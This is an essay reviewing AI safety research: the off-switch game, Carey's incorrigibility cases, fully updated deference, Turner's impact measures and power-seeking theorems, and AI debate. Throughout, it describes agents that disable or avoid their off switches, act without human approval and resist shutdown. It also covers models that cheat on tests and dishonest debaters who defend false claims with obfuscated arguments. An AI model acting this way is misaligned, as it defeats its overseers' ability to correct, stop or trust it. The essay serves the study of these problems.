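Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human blocks the action in the 40% of cases where it would cost 10. In general, with a human who always judges correctly, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best option is

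Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off (here 0.6 × 10 = 6), and the second is the advantage of waiting over acting (0.4 × 10 = 4). Neither can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, for the same reason that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

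The off-switch game improved on a 2015 attempt by Soares and colleagues to adjust a fixed goal so that a machine would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that approach could at best produce a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The robot in the game has a reason to keep its switch working and no reason to press it.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

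### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human judge wrongly with probability p. She allows a good action with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

At p = 0.1, waiting is worth 5 and is still clearly best. At p = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the robot prefers to act. The robot's best guess is that the action is good, and this guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than that. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, it would ignore anyone who was wrong more than 1% of the time.

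Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed this out themselves, using a model in which people err less when more is at stake. Their example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting for the human, and it loses if the human makes any mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model.

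Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the human does best when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence, so making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues worked out what the robot would do for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They called the error patterns assumed in the original paper "typically not realistic".

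### Errors in the robot's model

The theorem also assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose the robot assigns a 99% chance to the action being good when the true figure is 60%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot will act at once and earn 2 on average, although waiting would have earned 5.5. This mismatch between a formal model's assumptions and the world is called *misspecification*, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left it for future work.

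Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a programmer who gets a sign wrong. A safe action is always worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants, and the two cases are equally likely. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function. In the tenth, the error turns −50 into +54, so that robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It therefore takes the action when it is worth −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average outcome. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

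Carey then tried several ways of adding a shutdown button:

- **The robot decides whether to obey.** The faulty robot expects more from carrying on than from shutting down, so it ignores the instruction. The human still loses on average.
- **The programmers hard-code obedience.** The human asks for the safe action and then for shutdown. Working robots take the safe action, faulty ones stop at the button, and the average is 0.9.
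- **The robot can avoid the button.** It has to obey a shutdown instruction, but it can take a route on which she never gets to give one. The faulty robot takes that route, and the human loses again.
- **The robot gets a reward for shutting down.** If the reward is large, even working robots shut down and achieve nothing. If it only makes up for what the robot expects to lose, the button works when avoiding it is slightly costly and fails when avoiding it is slightly profitable.

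Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and preferred an override that depends on one small, verified piece of code to one that depends on all the robot's beliefs being right. He designed these scenarios to produce failures, so they don't show how common such errors would be. But people want an off switch for when something has gone wrong, and a mistake in the robot's goal is one of the most likely problems.

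### Other reasons not to wait

*Corrigibility* is the willingness of a machine to accept correction or shutdown. In 2022 Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave argued that it is fragile in this framework. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note, they showed that the main results need human feedback to be free. Waiting gains 4 in the example above, so if asking costs the human more than 4 in time and attention, the robot should act without asking. (An assistant that asked permission to pick up each mug would be corrigible and useless.)

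The original game also lasts only one round. If many rounds remain, being switched off after one bad suggestion prevents the robot from making better ones later, so it has a reason to stay on. Letting the human reject a suggestion without switching the robot off removes that reason, at least if she makes no mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified another gap in their conclusion. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide. With a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. Consulting a source that errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5, so the robot would do better to use that source instead.

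Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this into an objection called "fully updated deference". They argue that an AI can foresee a time when it will have learned all it can about what people want, so it does better by resisting shutdown until then and afterwards acting on what it has learned, even if its method of learning has given it terrible values. Russell replied that this could only happen if the AI had started by giving the truth a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives both sides.

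According to the blog, the dispute comes down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's sign error shows that this is possible, but how likely it is remains open. Russell adds that an AI whose values were only 0.1% off might still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

Two philosophical objections go further. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not value learning at all, and that even one that does might not learn what people actually prefer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a right answer to learn. The robot in an assistance game is unsure which utility function the human has but assumes she has one.

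### What the human can't see

In the original game the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. That is an odd assumption when the concern is machines that may know far more than people do. Garber and colleagues, who work at or with Russell's own research centre, dropped this assumption.

In the main example, a woman asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

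| Value of running the code | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human can't tell which kind of code it has written. Her best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair can do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. She then knows that any code it asks about is new-style, and the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goals exactly.

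Letting the assistant tell her what it has written solves the problem in this example. The assistant can then always wait for her decision, and the average rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the assistant send more messages, make the best assistant defer less often, because the pair can now coordinate on a plan in which the assistant acts alone.

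Although these policies maximize the human's payoff, Garber and colleagues argue that she might still object to them, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. In that case, she might want the switch to work even if that lowered her payoff. They leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

### The case for the model

The model's defenders don't claim that it solves the shutdown problem. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said building one into a current system would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals weren't good enough. He thought the model was useful for showing that researchers should improve those methods.

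The model's central lesson has held up. A machine has a reason to pay attention when someone reaches for the off switch if it is unsure of its goal, but it learns nothing from this if it treats the goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that AI agents will tend to resist human override, treats this as the strongest reply to its own argument, provided the conditions hold. Russell also defends writing down a method for learning human values instead of writing down the values themselves. He says that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, a correct algorithm is real progress over a guess.

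Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, called assistance games "math poetry about what we want", meaning that they describe how a good AI would behave without explaining how to build one. Nobody knows how to correctly specify the possible goals or the link between goals and behaviour. Shah isn't bothered by the lack of an off switch in a correctly specified assistant, just as parents aren't failing a furious toddler when they ignore the child's wish that they were dead. His main doubt is about deep learning, where developers select a program by its behaviour on training examples and can't choose whether it reasons about its own uncertainty.

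### Attempts to scale it up

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant has to work out what house the human is planning and help her build it.

A standard learning algorithm ended up doing almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the goal and the human's next move, and uses these predictions to plan ahead, much as programs for chess and Go do. With a simulated human, it built 27% of each house and cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human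 expert. It also learned from corrections, breaking other misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two. But the game has no off switch, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about shutdown.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the idea to language models that must decide whether to act on a vague request or ask about it. Their assistant lists what the user might mean, simulates her answers to a question, and asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks it reached 56% to 59% preference satisfaction, compared with 44% for a model trained for the purpose, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they were set to reason harder. Carey's objection still applies, because the assistant's probabilities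 come from a language model's own scoring and may be badly wrong.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which a robot that infers goals can easily become impossible to correct. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. At one point, she must place a block at the side if she wants the first shape, but can place it at the side or on top if she wants the second. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds that she wants the first. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure that she wanted the second, it will finish that shape whatever she does.

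The remedy is for the robot to treat her moves as signals of what she wants. If she wanted the second shape, she would have put the block on top, so when she puts it at the side she must want the first. This gives an exact solution in one step, but only for a special class of games. The general problem is still too hard to compute while a robot is working.

### Did the off-switch game crowd anything out?

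There is little sign that the off-switch model drew effort away from other work. Nine years after the off-switch paper, Laidlaw and colleagues still described assistance games as a "poorly studied" way to train AI assistants. A poorly studied method can't have taken much effort from other work, though a count of papers or researchers would be better evidence than that remark.

Work on other approaches to shutdown also continued. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems about why the problem is hard, and later work with colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that the agent accepts changes, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a different guarantee on Garber and colleagues' version of the game. These approaches have problems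 too. Thorstad points out that an agent trained to have no preference about how long it runs will choose at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could achieve far more in the long one. Meanwhile, researchers tested language models for shutdown resistance without using an assistance game.

The model's limits also became known early, partly because people with a rival view looked for them. MIRI researchers had helped pose the shutdown problem in 2015. MIRI funded Carey's paper, and Wängberg and colleagues' paper came from a workshop in MIRI's network. The original paper made the critics' work easier by listing several of its own weaknesses.

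The model helps explain why uncertainty is useful, but it does not provide a reliable off switch. That is a modest gain for a modest effort. A more likely danger is that people will repeat the theorem without its conditions. Even Thorstad, who is careful about the assumptions behind arguments that shutdown is hard, calls CIRL "one standard solution to the shutdown problem" and leaves the objections to a footnote.

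## Why did the author of leading side-effect and power-seeking theorems turn against them?

The off-switch game's main critics held a rival view of the problem. Alexander Turner has been a harsher critic of two other formal problems from the same years, both of which he did much to develop. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he worked until 2022 on measuring a machine's side effects and on proving that machines tend to seek power. He later wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours of work on the power-seeking theorems.

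He first worked on side effects. Someone who rewards a robot for crossing a room probably won't think to tell it not to break a vase on the way, and no one could list everything the robot should leave alone. An *impact measure* is a formula for how much an action disturbs the world. The designer subtracts it from the reward so that the robot avoids drastic actions of any kind.

Turner thought that a change matters when it affects what someone can achieve. A bomb that goes off in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but hardly matters to anybody. The obvious formula for side effects, which compares the world before and after a robot acts, misses this. It penalizes the robot when the hands of a clock move, and it treats moving a box the same as wedging it in a corner where nobody can get it out.

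### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this idea into a penalty. Besides its main reward R, the agent gets a set of auxiliary goals, which the researchers generated at random. For each goal i it learns Qᵢ(s, a), which measures how well it could do at that goal after taking action a in state s. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

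Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing by Scale(s), the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), cancels the units, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, with values of 10 and 6 if it stands still. Shoving a crate into a corner would change these to 4 and 7. The penalty before scaling is 6 + 1 = 7, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the shove lowers the robot's reward by 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29. If walking round the crate leaves both values nearly unchanged, the robot will go round.

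Random goals contain no information about crates or about what the designer wants. The argument for using them is that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make others harder too, since a wrecked machine is useless for almost all of them. An agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the right one, and the designer can correct the agent later.

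The penalty counts gains as well as losses because of the off switch. Disabling the switch improves an agent's prospects on nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from doing so.

Turner and colleagues tested the method (AUP) in five tiny grid worlds. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with relative reachability, an earlier measure that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

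| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP, no look-ahead | AUP, nine-step look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
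| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The vase failure happens when a side-effect measure compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted. The vase broke in that world, so the measure penalizes the agent for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the conveyor belt.

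The off-switch row is more worrying. In that world, the agent has two time steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing in the first, it can still disable the switch in the second, so acting immediately seems to change very little. With staying on as the one auxiliary goal and the discount rate from the experiments, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would give 250. The version that passed could predict the shutdown because it had a perfect model of its world, which no household robot has.

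Turner and colleagues credited their method's win over relative reachability mainly to design choices, and expected the older measure to pass all five tests with the same choices. Their method also penalizes the agent for finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, and the agent earns 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

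### From dozens of states to billions

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Disturbing one cell can cause changes long after the agent has left. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP needed more research before it could cope with large worlds that change by themselves.

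In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) penalized an agent for changing its ability to achieve a single auxiliary goal. Before the penalty applied, the agent moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The researchers measured how much the agent damaged green patterns on the grid, which the main reward ignored.

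| Task | Side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The result in the last row is remarkable for a penalty built on a nearly arbitrary number, but the other rows are more ordinary. In two of the four tasks, a crude penalty for any change from the starting position prevented more damage than AUP did, though on the last task the crude penalty usually left the agent with no reward. The researchers also tested on the same levels the agents had trained on. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

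Turner doubted the target before he doubted the mathematics. He told AXRP in 2021 that even with a perfect impact measure, developers would still have to choose how much impact to allow, and competition would push some of them to allow too much. He added that such a measure didn't address whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers gave it. The interviewer also raised a flaw in the formula. Suppose a robot opens a door on a windy day, and the wind will wreck the room unless the robot closes it. Closing the door counts as a change from doing nothing, so the penalty discourages it. Turner said he didn't yet know how to remove this flaw without losing the benefits of comparing actions with doing nothing.

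Paul Christiano had a broader objection. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI made the world faster and harder to follow, and he couldn't see what "low impact" would mean for a system whose job was to help people cope with that. Turner received a grant despite doubts about the approach. Oliver Habryka, who recommended it, wrote at the time that impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems. Without endorsements from other researchers he trusted, he would have worried about diverting attention from better approaches.

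### Measuring power

AUP worked with random goals, and Turner told AXRP that he had no formal explanation of why. His next paper began as an attempt to find one.

It also took on the general form of Russell's point about the coffee robot. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, capable machines will tend to stay alive and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that it projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reached its conference version in 2021, tried to settle the matter by proof. They defined an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

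POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R is the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards if its reward function were R, with later rewards discounted by γ. E averages over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the sum of rewards into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. From state A, the agent can only move to one absorbing state, which it can never leave. If that state has reward r, the agent collects γr + γ²r + … = γr/(1 − γ). To get the POWER of A, we multiply this by (1 − γ)/γ, which leaves r, and then take the average, which is 1/2 for any γ.

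From state B, the agent can choose among three absorbing states, and an optimal agent picks the one with the highest reward. The chance that all three rewards are below x is x³, so the highest reward averages 3/4, which is the POWER of B. With n choices, the POWER would be n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

### What the theorem proves

Now suppose an agent must choose between A, whose only ending is shutdown, and B, which has three endings. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four endings in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of B's endings gets it in the other 18. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward should avoid shutdown in those 18 cases.

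Turner and colleagues generalized this. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states produces at least as many versions that favour the action as oppose it. They proved that when one set of endings contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour reaching the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single ending that the agent can't leave, so an optimal agent will usually avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

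This answers the complaint about human instincts, because the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and doesn't require a fear of death or love of power. But POWER is less closely tied to good choices than the title suggests. An appendix describes a small environment in which going to the state with more POWER is a detour, and is therefore the wrong choice for two-thirds of reward functions.

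The paper acknowledges other limits. The theorem covers only worlds with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe completely, and only agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. It also counts every shuffle equally, although designers try to pick good rewards. Turner and colleagues also suggested that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they labelled this a conjecture and wrote that their results didn't prove that superintelligent machines would seek power.

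### Turner's own verdicts

Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 and wrote an account of his mistakes. In 2019 Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for AXRP, had suggested that he sketch the whole alignment problem. The idea made him uncomfortable, and he told himself he should read more papers first. He wrote that he had stayed with "more comfortable work with well-defined boundaries" because proving new theorems felt good. He thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier, and he called AUP pointless for aligning very advanced AI.

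Turner's language got stronger in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he blamed a mistaken belief about reinforcement learning for the hours he had misdirected and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", citing two of his own papers. Later that year he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people about what reinforcement learning is likely to produce.

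Turner's account is better evidence of crowding out than Carlini's testimony about his colleagues, because Turner can say what he would have done instead. His later career supports his account, since he went on to study how training shapes a network's motives and then how to steer language models by editing their activations. But it is mainly one man's testimony about a few years of his own work. He also changed his mind about the science in the same period, so some of his regret is about having been wrong rather than about having worked on something too convenient.

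### Reward is not the optimization target

His technical reason concerns what a reward does during training. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximize reward, which makes the reward function sound like the agent's goal. The usual update for a neural network looks like this:

Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log π(a | s)

After the network takes action a in situation s, training adjusts its parameters θ to make that action more or less likely. A measures how much better the result was than expected, and α is a fixed step size. The reward enters the equation only through A, so it sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. The equation doesn't require the network to represent the reward or to want it.

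Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that the robot's network was using to find and move the rubbish. The network may learn to pursue tidy rooms, or something else that coincided with the presses. The presses won't strengthen computations about the button itself if the network wasn't running any.

Proofs that some simple algorithms converge to the optimal policy assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner points out that such a learner would have to try every addictive drug, and such a robot would soon destroy itself. So the theorem describes perfect agents for each possible reward function, but training produces imperfect agents whose goals, if any, may not match their reward function.

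Another researcher had told Turner much of this years earlier, in an online exchange. The researcher argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and that thinking about it would mislead people. Turner replied that one has to start with a simple model, as physicists do when they treat a cow as a sphere. He later wrote that ignoring the researcher's advice had made his work much less useful.

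Turner has had to revise his replacement view as well. He has since conceded that he overlooked how much text about reward language models are trained on before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present, and he now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward for its own sake. He still expects this not to happen without deliberate encouragement. Models often cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, but Turner counts that as finding an unintended way to do the task. In an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials.

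### Dropping the optimality assumption

Before giving up on the theorems, Turner tried to extend them beyond optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is *retargetable* if changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If one set is larger in the right way, most settings lead to outcomes in that set.

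The result doesn't require the agent to be optimal. With the same four endings, an agent that always picks the *worst* one also avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 orders, because each ending is as likely to have the lowest reward as the highest. The result also covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome and agents that choose the best of a few random plans. It doesn't cover a machine that shuts down whatever its settings, because that machine can't be redirected.

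This theorem is much broader, and Turner thought it was more likely to apply to real systems, but someone still has to show that the settings steer a trained network in the required way. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", an assumption he was about to reject. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered all the goals that fit the rewards an agent saw in training, assumed that the agent learns one of them, and proved that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

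By 2024 Turner objected to counting of this kind altogether. He borrowed an argument that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had used against predictions that AI will scheme against its developers. Networks trained on a sample of four-digit additions learn to add, even though almost all the functions that fit the sample give wrong answers to new sums. Someone counting functions would wrongly predict that the networks can't add. The number of functions with some property therefore doesn't show how likely training is to find one. The example doesn't show that training avoids power-seeking either, and Turner excluded systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous, so his criticism gives no reason to worry less about those.

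### How far the theorems are from catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even if all these problems had answers, the theorems would fall short of what people use them for. He separates three claims: that power might help with a wide range of goals, that many agents might then pursue it, and that they might pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", and evidence for the first two doesn't establish it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

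Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown suggest that a machine trying to take over would resist being stopped, but not that a machine would want to take over. POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to seek it.

Thorstad's best objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem's own arithmetic, if Dreamland has 97 endings and the rest of the world has 3, the best reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of shuffles, so most reward functions now favour going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but it means that counting states was a poor guide from the start.

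Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real goals by shuffling them. He considers a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. In 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the values the man places on these options, a crime ranks first. His decency still wouldn't be luck, because his upbringing didn't pick his values by shuffling. Thorstad expects something similar of an AI that has learned a lot about human morality.

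This last step is the weakest. For example, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how it will act halfway through a task. But his main conclusion, that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, seems right for the 2021 theorem, and Turner and colleagues had already said nearly as much.

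### What the theorems were good for

Not everyone shares Turner's regret. A DeepMind researcher who had also given up on impact measures replied to his 2022 account by asking why he wished he had stopped the power-seeking work sooner. She thought others might build on his definitions to design systems without power-seeking incentives. She had also often sent machine learning researchers to the paper, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older essays. Turner answered that the work was better than nothing, but he couldn't imagine anyone looking back and saying that alignment would have failed without it.

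Theorems like Turner's are useful for persuading sceptics and for replacing a loose idea with one that people can test for errors. Thorstad could build Dreamland only because Turner had written down exactly what he meant by "most". But readers can forget a theorem's conditions, as with the off-switch theorem, and Turner came to fear this.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position. Using a formal definition of power close to Turner's, it argues that instrumental convergence is partly true but has limited use for predicting what future machines will do. The prediction is stronger if those machines will have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. On this view, the prediction depends on how much power a machine could gain, which counting reward functions doesn't measure.

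Turner is still fond of much of the work. In the 2024 reflections where he imagined a retraction, he also wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis and that his definitions captured something real. He thought AUP might one day help train AI agents to check with someone before doing anything drastic, though he acknowledged that simply telling them to check might be enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since criticized AUP for needing an optimal value function for every auxiliary goal, offering no principled way to choose λ, and guaranteeing nothing about how often an agent will overstep.

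## What happened when debate and interpretability researchers tested their own proxies?

Turner judged his theorems mostly in hindsight, but two other groups of safety researchers tested their simplified problems while still working on them. One group studies debates between AI systems, and the other tries to work out what a neural network represents internally.

Debate is a proposal for supervising work that people can't check on their own. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training an AI by having two copies argue over a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. A judge who couldn't answer the question might still see which debater had caught the other in a mistake. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical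 question.

### A weak judge and two perfect debaters

They also had a mathematical reason for optimism. Replace the human judge with a program H that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions it can settle then depend on how many statements the debaters, Alice and Bob, may make:

| Statements | Alice wins if | Class of questions |
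|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P: easy to answer |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: answers are easy to check |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

∃x means that Alice can make some statement x, and ∀y means that her statement works whatever reply y Bob gives. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than P.

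For example, suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She also has to say how many lie in each half, so she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits that range the same way, and Bob again challenges the half with the false count. This continues until one number is left, perhaps 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only needs to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of 100 numbers takes about seven rounds, and a range of a billion takes about thirty.

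The judge does very little work here, but both debaters need exact counts for every range, and no known method finds those quickly when the numbers are large. Irving and colleagues gave their debaters unlimited computing power and warned that the complexity results were "analogies only". In their one small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

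### Flaws that neither debater can find

By 2020 a team that included Christiano had tried debate on people. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates over physics problems, with judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found plenty of tricks, and the team changed the rules to prevent these tricks. For example, debaters who dodged questions had to commit to explicit claims, and those who relied on ambiguous wording faced cross-examination.

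The team had no remedy for one tactic, the *obfuscated argument*. For example, computers can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still insist that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, she would have to make progress on factoring the number, which may be far too hard for either debater.

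Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argue for two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one of them is wrong, but nobody knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each claim by splitting it in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims with one error among them, and a judge who checks one claim at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

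A judge who distrusted long and fragile arguments could end up rejecting honest ones, because honest arguments about physics also turned out to be long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent could claim that these arguments, too, must contain a mistake somewhere.

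Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that they could have checked in full. Experts are often right to be confident for reasons they can't spell out in steps a layperson could follow, and debate gives them no good way to use such knowledge.

Irving and others had seen years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The experiments showed that people can exploit this in ordinary language, apparently on every physics question the team studied. The team hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so the tactic may be less reliable than it looked. Still, the theory had assumed unlimited computing power on its first page, and it took two years and many physics problems to show how much depended on that assumption.

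### Two repairs to the theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole computation, the other, Bob, points to a step that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. To judge a contract drafted by an AI, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

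Obfuscation no longer works because Alice can't leave any of the argument for later. But she now has to write all of it down in a form that a patient person could follow, and debate was originally attractive because nobody would have to do that. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be hopeless in practice because an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to produce.

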